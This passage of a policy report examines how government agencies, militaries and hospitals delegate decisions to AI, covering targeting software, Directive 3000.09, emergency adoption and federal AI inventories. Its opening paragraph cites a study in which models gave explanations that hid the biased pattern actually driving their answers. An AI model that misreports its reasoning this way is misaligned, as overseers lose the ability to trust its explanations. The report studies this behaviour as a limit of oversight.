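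Caputo presents these ideas as preliminary. The requirement to give reasons is the most useful, but it transfers imperfectly to AI because agencies must give their true reasons, and a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct choice was always A. The models then chose A more often, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Those models are now very old. Caputo hopes that better ways to inspect AI systems will eventually provide more assurance than people can get from human agencies. Inspection already does so in one respect, since an agency can ask a model the same question 1,000 times and change one fact each time, a test that human officials would not accept.

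Officials and AI models are less comparable when it comes to punishment. An official who misleads Congress can lose her job or face prosecution, which encourages honesty. An agency can quickly replace a model, but the model has no career to protect. The government can still put legal pressure on the company that supplies the model, as CMS did when it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay.

The existing limits on delegation may also be too weak to copy. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle was 1935. In 2025 it upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates the figures behind a charge on telephone carriers. The Federal Communications Commission has the final say, but the charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. That may be harmless for arithmetic, but if courts applied the same reasoning to AI,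 an agency could let a model decide almost anything as long as an official kept the power to object.

A better rule would reserve some of the earlier work for people, as well as the final approval. Limits on what AI may decide are an obvious place to start, because if a model drafts them, its draft shapes the regulator's choice. Staff could write the first version, then use AI to look for mistakes. Few agencies write many such rules, so the delay would be small.

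## Defense: rules on force and adoption under rivalry

In November 2012, ten years before ChatGPT's release, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which limits what a weapon may decide. It did so before it had many weapons that the limits would affect, which supports the second premise, that institutions can write rules on decision rights in time. But a commander who expects the enemy to hand decisions to machines has a strong reason to do it first. The claim that friction slows adoption in defense also needs its own evidence, since Narayanan and Kapoor leave armies out of their analysis.

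### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and that human judgment doesn't mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The US government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term", and the 2023 revision kept the 2012 wording, according to CNAS (2023), a defense think tank.

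How much review a weapon needs depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile | A person, though software may find, track and rank candidates | None |
| Supervised defense of bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks | The weapon, while a person can stop it | None |
| Non-lethal devices, such as jammers, used against equipment | The device | None |
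| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Before development and again before use |

Three senior officials must approve the last type of weapon each time. Before anyone uses it, the officials must verify that it has gone through realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it and that trained operators can switch it off. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the 2026 defense act, requires the department to explain any waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days.

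Shortly before the 2023 revision, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The exemptions may have covered everything the military wanted to build, or the directive may have discouraged people from proposing anything else. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders read it as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, although it only required a review. If this misreading discouraged proposals, the unclear rule slowed delegation more than its text required, and the 2023 revision may have removed some of the delay by clarifying the process.

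The directive's biggest gap is software that recommends targets or plans. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, and a weapon whose software finds and ranks targets still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator makes the selection. Suppose a program ranks 200 buildings, an officer approves the top 50 in an afternoon, and pilots bomb them. The directive doesn't require senior review, because a person selected every target. But if the officer nearly always follows the ranking, the program has in practice chosen what to bomb.

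The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in 2023 that it doesn't cover police, border forces or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What changed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that listed testing, certification, security approvals and contracting among the obstacles to remove. It created a board that can waive internal requirements that are not imposed by statute. It also set a goal of making leading AI models available to staff within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

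In June, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), requires reliable, controllable AI and keeps commanders accountable, but it also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The department must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. It is not publicly clear whether the department met the September 3 deadline for the update.

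Annual review could help the directive keep up with the technology, but it also makes the rule easier to weaken. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to Congress that the key phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego demanded to know how an updated directive would protect US troops and argued that it would increase the risk to civilians.

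Some lawmakers want to put the rule into statute. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), the day before Trump signed his memorandum, and a Senate panel approved its own text on human judgment that month. The House Armed Services Committee addressed the larger gap in its defense bill for 2027, which would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change." *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, likewise argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system.

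This would be the most useful change to the directive. But it would require many more reviews, and three senior officials can't examine every planning tool. They could reserve full review for software that recommends people or buildings to attack, and let lower-ranking officials review software for supply planning.

### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk reports that it passed one million unique users within two months. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had 1.5 million users and that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that by the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform, it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million.

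Use therefore rose from about 3% of the workforce to 50% in six months. In the logistic model, that is a *k* of about 7 a year, nearly five times that of the fast case. From June to August, *k* fell to about 1.2, close to the rate among lawyers. Once the department had cleared one platform, procurement and security checks barely delayed the next million users.

These adoption figures, like others, are weak evidence of how much staff delegate to AI. TNW's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that the Pentagon has published no error rates or internal assessment of the platform's output, so outsiders can't tell whether staff are right to trust it.

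### Seconds per target

AI came to targeting more slowly. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, in 2017. In early 2024 a US official told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked its suggestions. An Army officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Faster approval isn't necessarily worse, because the work before it may have improved, but 45 seconds leaves little time to look for evidence the software missed.

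In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender in the Gaza war, and that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so their account is hard to verify. If it is accurate, people kept formal authority over each strike but largely left the choice of whom to kill to software.

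US forces have since used AI in larger operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites newspaper reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the campaign against Iran. There seem to be no public figures for how long officers spent checking its output in either case. Trump told Time magazine that a person would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). That would not limit how much the person relies on the AI, and officers under time pressure are probably at least as prone to automation bias as doctors.

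Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum decision time before an autonomous weapon may kill. If Congress also applied a two-minute minimum to target lists, an officer could approve at most 30 targets an hour, the same rate as before Maven. Commanders would resist that limit, and crews defending a ship from missiles would need an exemption. Officers could also let the two minutes pass without checking the target carefully. The Army could learn more by planting known false targets in exercises and publishing how often officers approve them.

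### Ukraine

Ukraine shows how quickly obstacles to adoption can fall when an army is under attack. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so software that can finish the flight alone is immediately useful. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The government program Brave1 also helps developers test products with front-line units, replacing some of the slow trials a peacetime army would run.

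In most of these drones, a pilot picks the target and the software guides the last part of the flight. The US directive would class them as semi-autonomous and require no senior review. Ukraine has at least once used drones whose AI identified the targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

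A person chose the field and the moment, and under US policy that could count as human judgment over the use of force. The United States would have required senior review of the Bakhmut drones, but the reviewers could have approved them.

Ars Technica described the attack as a one-time test. If that is accurate, even an army fighting for its country's survival did not rush to use such weapons routinely. It may have had practical reasons, since a drone that attacks everyone in a field can also kill its own side's soldiers. But restraint is harder to maintain if the enemy abandons it, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to autonomous machines.

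### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two contract limits, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which the company considered current AI too unreliable. The government refused any such restrictions, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

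After Trump's February 27 order to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it relied on the model more than the civilian agencies that switched within days.

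Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy, with limited exceptions.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*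 (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute raises the question of whether a supplier may set limits on military decisions when the law sets none. Anthropic had a reasonable case, because it knew its model's weaknesses better than the buyer did and companies often refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. A contract can also take effect in weeks, while Congress has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment".

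The government's best argument is that elected leaders should set the rules on force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. An army with five suppliers could otherwise end up with five sets of rules on killing. Commanders also can't accept a supplier that might switch off a system during a battle. But a contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier the technical means to switch the system off. The supplier would then have to go to court over a breach, and it might never learn of one.

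Contract limits are also fragile, because the buyer can go elsewhere. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the order against Anthropic. The agreement bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. This rules out little, since Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons choose their own targets. A supplier's limit can protect people for a few months while legislators write a law, but it is a poor substitute for one, because the supplier can drop it to win a contract and the public may never see its terms.

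### The UN talks

A treaty could reassure an army that its rivals accept the same limits. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. By the middle of the week at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block them.

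After 12 years, the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Negotiations over that mandate collapsed on November 21. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, blames Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also describes the result as minimal.

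The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties reduced the use of both weapons, but the United States and Russia never joined them. Rivals can sometimes agree on narrower limits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding, but the two rivals made it before either had an obvious reason to give up human control.

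### Does rivalry cancel friction?

Rivalry weakens the friction that slows adoption. Army Times (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from a budget of $225 million the year before. Republican Senator Joni Ernst said that policy had to grow with the spending, "and this is where we probably lag behind."

But armies that want to move quickly often can't. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to counter China. It reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. Even with money and an order from above, it had to manufacture the drones, make them work together and train troops to use them. Defending against drones has also been slow. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson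 who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the following month, after Iran had used drones against US forces, Hegseth had to correct his guidance on speeding up approvals.

Hegseth's latest remedy for purchasing that can't keep pace with technology is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Two months later, the department was still setting deadlines to establish it, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

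The delays mostly affect weapons, which the department has to build, test and supply with trained crews. Software can reach half the workforce in six months, and the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets. It therefore covers weapons better than the software through which decisions could be delegated to AI sooner.

Rivalry can also delay rules, as it did in Geneva. If it doubled *k* from 0.5 to 1 a year and added three years to a five-year rule-making process, the rules would arrive 3.4 years after lock-in (set at 50% adoption) instead of 4.2 years before it. These numbers are invented, but they show why rivalry can be dangerous even if adoption stays well below the fast case.

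Lock-in may start with the loss of trained staff. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven aimed to have about 20 people do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the Army stopped training other people for this work, it would struggle to do it without the software. But armies have a reason to keep such skills that a benefits office lacks, because an enemy will try to jam or destroy the software. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. Targeting staff could likewise practice with the AI switched off, which would also show how many targets 20 people can still check properly.

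## What emergencies do to institutional friction

Ukraine's army cut short its peacetime trials when Russia attacked, and civilian institutions can drop their own procedures just as abruptly. In March 2020, US courts, hospitals and Medicare took only weeks to revise practices that had barely changed in decades. If a crisis can speed up AI adoption in the same way, slow adoption in ordinary years is a poor guide to how long these sectors have to set rules.

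A declared emergency weakens several kinds of friction at once. The FDA can authorize an unapproved test or drug if the product "may be effective", a much lower standard than ordinary approval. Governments can also buy without competition. Britain's National Audit Office found that by the end of July 2020 the government had awarded about £18 billion in pandemic contracts, £10.5 billion of it without a competitive tender. In March 2020 the US health secretary also protected the makers and users of pandemic drugs, tests and devices from most lawsuits. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the protection runs until the end of 2029.

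Emergencies also make professionals less cautious, because waiting starts to look as risky as acting. In a normal year, a doctor has little to gain from rushing to try an unproven tool, but in April 2020 patients were dying while hospitals gathered evidence.

Many of these decisions were right, but for AI it matters whether institutions return to their old rules afterwards. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that national crises act on government like a ratchet. Its powers grow in the emergency and shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs adds that opportunists inside and outside government contribute to this at every phase. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes the 19th-century sociologist William Graham Sumner, who argued that a government can't simply drop a social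 experiment because the experiment "enters into the life of the society".

Critics object that the thesis lacks a mechanism, since a legislature that can relax a rule can also restore it. Others think Higgs's explanation depends too much on his own dislike of government. This section needs only a narrower version of the thesis, which is that people will defend an emergency measure they have come to rely on, while measures nobody relies on should disappear. The pandemic is a fair test of this.

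### Medicare's temporary telehealth rules

Before 2020, Medicare paid for video visits mainly in rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to a clinic to have one. In March 2020 the health secretary waived these limits. Visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to CMS's *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021).

KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that 6.9% of eligible patients used telehealth in the first quarter of 2020 and 46.7% in the second. In the logistic model, that increase corresponds to a *k* of about 10 a year, higher than for the Pentagon's chatbot platform. If AI is taking over a class of decisions at a slow *k* of 0.5 a year, and a crisis raises *k* to 10 for three months, delegation spreads as far in those three months as it otherwise would in five years. If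 nobody reverses the jump, a rule that would have come 4.2 years before lock-in instead comes about six months after it.

Telehealth use later fell partway back. The share of patients who used it at least once in the year dropped from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 23% in 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026). The 840,000 visits in 2019 can't have reached more than about 3% of eligible patients, so use has settled at about half its peak and at least seven times its old level, much as Higgs would predict. KFF describes recent use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks of the emergency.

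The waivers were supposed to end with the public health emergency. Congress has extended them six times.

| Congress acted in | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ended |
| December 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| February 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

Congress missed two of these deadlines. Coverage of many services lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again, briefly, after January 30, 2026. Both times Congress restored it retroactively, according to KFF and the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. Congress has made only some of the changes permanent, mainly for mental health care. In December 2026, more than three and a half years after the emergency ended, most of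 the expansion was still officially temporary.

The people who rely on it are easy to identify. ASHA (2026), the association of US speech and hearing specialists, credited its own "sustained advocacy" for its members' inclusion in the latest extension and is pressing to make it permanent. Similarly, Medicare had planned to stop paying for remote patient monitoring by outside companies but postponed the change until 2029 after an outcry from the industry, according to *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026).

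Telehealth may well deserve to stay. KFF cites federal investigators who found high-risk billing patterns among only 0.2% of the providers who billed for it in the first year of the pandemic. Doctors also still make the decisions, so ending the waivers would inconvenience patients but would not require doctors to relearn skills. An AI system that took over decisions in a crisis might acquire the same defenders, whether or not it deserved to stay.

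### Courts that went remote and mostly came back

Civil courts had held almost no remote hearings before March 2020, when every state began holding them, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Courts Embraced Technology, Met the Pandemic Challenge, and Revolutionized Their Operations* (2021). In Texas, administrators tested several products, then bought Zoom licenses for every judge in the state. Courthouse News reported that within a month of the first virtual courtroom there, about 1,300 judges had held more than 8,500 remote proceedings. The total passed a million by February 2021, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pandemic Spurs Technology Revolution in State Civil Courts* (2021). Government Technology's *Remote Hearings May Take Longer, but They Serve More People* reports that in eight Texas counties that spring, 85% of the participating judges' hearings were remote, and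 that remote hearings took about a third longer than those in person.

Most of this didn't last. Texas judges held about 108,000 Zoom hearings a month in 2020 and about 11,000 a month in 2023, according to *Courts' Use of Zoom Hearings Plummets Post-Pandemic* (Elliott, 2023). That year, the state's supreme court also adopted a rule that judges can require a remote appearance where witnesses testify only with good cause or the parties' agreement. A remote jury trial always needs the parties' agreement.

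California kept much more of its pandemic shift to remote hearings. Its courts held about 1.2 million civil and 550,000 criminal proceedings with at least one remote participant in the year to August 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report on the Use of Remote Technology in Civil and Criminal Actions* (2025). The council doesn't report what share of all hearings these were. It has rescinded its April 2020 emergency rule, but legislators replaced the rule with a temporary statute that they have repeatedly extended. At least eight other states, including Texas, have made some remote operations permanent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Court Hearings Earn Permanent Spot After Pandemic's End* (2023).

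Texas could go back to in-person trials because the courtrooms were still there and everyone knew how to use them. Jennifer Doan, a Texas lawyer, said at the state bar's 2023 annual meeting that she never wanted another Zoom trial. Texas's return to the courtroom is good evidence that fast adoption doesn't have to end in lock-in, provided the old way of working survives the emergency.

The speed at which courts can change is less reassuring. In spring 2025, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), a survey of 443 judges and court staff, found that courts had generally been slow to adopt AI, yet the same kinds of courts had learned to use Zoom in a month. They have probably been slow with AI more because they had no urgent reason to hurry than because they couldn't.

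### The Epic Deterioration Index

Hospitals also turned to AI. Epic, the health record supplier, released its Deterioration Index in 2017. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient's risk of getting much worse from 0 to 100. In April 2020, dozens of hospitals were using it on Covid patients while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), a summary of an investigation by the health news site STAT. Normally a hospital would have tested it on hundreds of patients first. In May, Epic (2020) announced that more than 50 health systems were using the index and finding it effective for Covid.

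The first independent test, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), covered 392 Covid hospitalizations at one academic medical center, 103 of which ended in intensive care, ventilation or death. The index had an AUC of 0.79, much higher than that of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan. At a high threshold it flagged about 55 patients, roughly 40 of whom deteriorated, but it missed about 60 others who also deteriorated. A doctor could reasonably act on a high score but could not rely on a low one to rule out deterioration.

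Later tests on general hospital patients gave mixed results. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested the index in eight Midwestern hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC, based on each patient's highest score, was only 0.685. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across 362,926 hospital stays. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.808, slightly below the 0.829 for NEWS, a free score that a nurse can work out without a computer. At the high-risk threshold, the index's median warning time was one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS.

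Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the product that came first in that comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the index appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, and describe a small Stanford study in which patients whose scores triggered an alert seemed less likely to need emergency escalation. The index was probably of some use but not clearly better than a free alternative, though hospitals could not have known either of those things in April 2020.

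By 2023 hundreds of hospitals had adopted the index. Edelson and colleagues note that the FDA had never formally vetted it, although the agency considers such software a medical device. An opinion piece from Brown University (2021) called the hurried rollout a "worrisome precedent". The pandemic may not have caused all of the later spread, since Epic was already supplying the index with its record system. But the pandemic removed the usual occasion for testing the index, and nothing afterwards forced hospitals to test it.

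### Emergency measures that ended

Officials later withdrew some pandemic measures. In April 2020 the FDA authorized an antibody test made by Chembio, but revoked the authorization in June after laboratory checks found more false results than expected. Australia launched a contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020, and Parliament soon passed a law requiring the government to shut it down and delete its data once it was no longer needed. The app found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed, and the government closed it in August 2022.

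| Measure | End date | Visible failure | Who relied on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chembio's test | Tied to the emergency | Yes | Few, since there were other tests | Gone in two months |
| COVIDSafe | When no longer needed | Yes | Hardly anyone | Gone in about two years |
| Remote hearings in Texas | Emergency orders expired | Partly | Some judges and lawyers | Down about 90% |
| Medicare telehealth | Yes, moved six times | Little | Millions of patients and their clinicians | Still in force |
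| Deterioration Index | None | Hard to see | Hospitals that built alerts around it | Spread further |

An expiry date evidently isn't enough to end an emergency measure, because the telehealth rules have had seven. The date forces a decision, and legislators will extend the measure if many people would lose something without it. The narrower version of the ratchet fits these cases fairly well, though five cases chosen with hindsight can't prove it.

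Errors by AI that settles decisions would probably be hard to detect, like those of the Deterioration Index and unlike those of the antibody test. A laboratory can show that a test is wrong by trying it on known samples. When a risk score misses a patient who then gets worse, the staff see the decline but not the score's error. Similarly, a wrongly refused benefits claim looks the same as a correctly refused one.

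### Backlogs and budget cuts

Some emergencies develop slowly, and nobody declares them. An office loses staff, its queue grows, and eventually a manager can argue that using AI without much checking is better than leaving people waiting. An Agriculture Department official gave this sort of reason for dropping routine human approval.

Britain's asylum system had about 91,000 cases awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024. In April 2025 the Home Office published trial results for two AI tools, which ministers presented as a way to speed up decisions. One summarized asylum interviews and saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. The other searched for policy information about applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview.

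Officials still made the decisions, but an asylum claim can depend on one sentence that a summary leaves out. The gain was also smaller than one might expect from a backlog. If the two tools together saved an hour per case, they would save 91,000 hours across the whole queue, about a year's work for 57 full-time caseworkers. A government worried about the summaries could have hired that many people instead, though it would have had to train them.

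Slow emergencies may weaken human decision-making more than sudden ones. A pandemic has a legal beginning and end, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to keep the exceptions. A staff shortage has no legal end to force that decision. A budget cut also removes the people who could take the work back, whereas judges and doctors were still employed during the pandemic.

### Rules for the next emergency

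Legislators can write emergency rules for AI before they need them. Three would help most: an exception that expires automatically, a log of every decision made under it, and a duty to restore human review afterwards. The first independent test of the Deterioration Index needed only ten weeks of patient data from one medical center, so an emergency permission could lapse after, say, six months unless the hospital had published a similar test. Whether the permission continued would then depend less on legislators' sympathy for its users.

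The EU's AI Act lets national authorities allow a high-risk system into use before the usual checks are complete, for reasons such as public security or protecting life, but only for a limited period. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can start using a system before they request permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's output. This exception will have no effect until the high-risk duties apply, from December 2027. A stricter version has applied to live facial recognition by police since February 2025. Officers who start without permission in an emergency must request it within 24 hours, and they must delete the results if they don't get it.

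Those clauses deal with suspects and dangerous products. They would do little about a welfare office that stops reading files during a recession, because they don't require anyone to bring human review back. Canada's directive on automated decisions comes a little closer. It requires departments to have a contingency plan or backup in case a system at its top two impact levels is unavailable, but the backup could be another piece of software.

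No jurisdiction seems to have all three rules for AI. The duty to restore human review is the hardest to write, because it has little effect if the reviewers have left. A legislature could require any office that suspends human review in an emergency to keep its reviewers employed until the suspension expires, and to have them decide a sample of cases every month. Offices would then save much less by suspending review, so they would have less reason to prolong the suspension.

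## Public data on adoption speed and rule speed

To target rules for AI decisions well, a legislature needs to know which offices use AI and how much they depend on it. Since an executive order in December 2020, most US federal agencies have had to report their uses of AI, and the White House budget office (OMB) combines the reports into an unusually detailed public inventory.

### What the federal inventory counts

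The federal AI inventory for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, and Veterans Affairs accounts for almost half of those. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses, about half the total. The true share may be lower, because AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's data, finds 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, or 41%. Adding the 338 entries that list no stage gives exactly 1,818, so Global Government Forum may have counted them as deployed or piloted.

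Reports of the growth since 2024 also differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts it at 105%, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. The 105% figure starts from the 1,757 uses that 37 agencies had reported in December 2024, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. The lower figure starts from the 2,133 uses from 41 agencies that were in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* by January 23, 2025. The extra 376 match the entries of four agencies that apparently filed late, mainly the Justice Department with 240. The lower figure, 69%, is better because the 105% figure counts Justice's uses in 2025 but not in 2024.

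Even the 69% figure overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much. The agency had started listing previously unreported research and development uses. Without NASA, growth was 51%. NASA had been one of the two largest reporters in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its total fell in 2024 because the government clarified which research counted, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Energy Department's total fell for the same reason, then rose from 79 to 340. Without either agency, growth was 40%.

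Some of the increase is surely real. GAO found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024. But these counts can't give a value for *k*, because *k* describes the growth of a share, and nobody knows how many uses agencies could have in total.

It isn't clear what counts as one use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, while others didn't list them at all. GAO checked two of Homeland Security's cybersecurity entries and found that one wasn't AI. A tool that three people are testing counts as one entry, as does a tool that affects every benefits claim.

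The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it includes neither Project Maven nor the Pentagon's 1.7 million chatbot users. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software in bulk, including summarizing long reports and writing first drafts. An agency must list such a use separately if it considers the use high-impact. Otherwise, a caseworker could rely on a chatbot's summaries to decide claims, and the public would see only that her agency uses AI to summarize documents.

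Researchers also struggle to follow a tool from one year to the next. Agencies are supposed to give each use an identifier, but OMB lets them leave it out of their public lists, and Brookings reports that the health department, State and Education, among others, published none. Without one, a renamed tool can look like one system ending and another starting. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The Justice Department has two entries for what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, and it labels only one of them high-impact.

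AI Analytics counts only 16 of 445 high-impact uses with an established appeal process. That figure overstates the problem, because 317 entries have no answer to the question and OMB requires one only for fully deployed uses. Brookings looked at deployed high-impact uses alone and found that more than 85% lacked some required information on safeguards, counting "in progress" as missing. Some agencies have since added the missing information or removed the high-impact label.

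### Gaps in Homeland Security's entries

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) argued that Homeland Security had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Yet GAO had found in February that the department's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO checked whether the information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether it let the public judge the risks.

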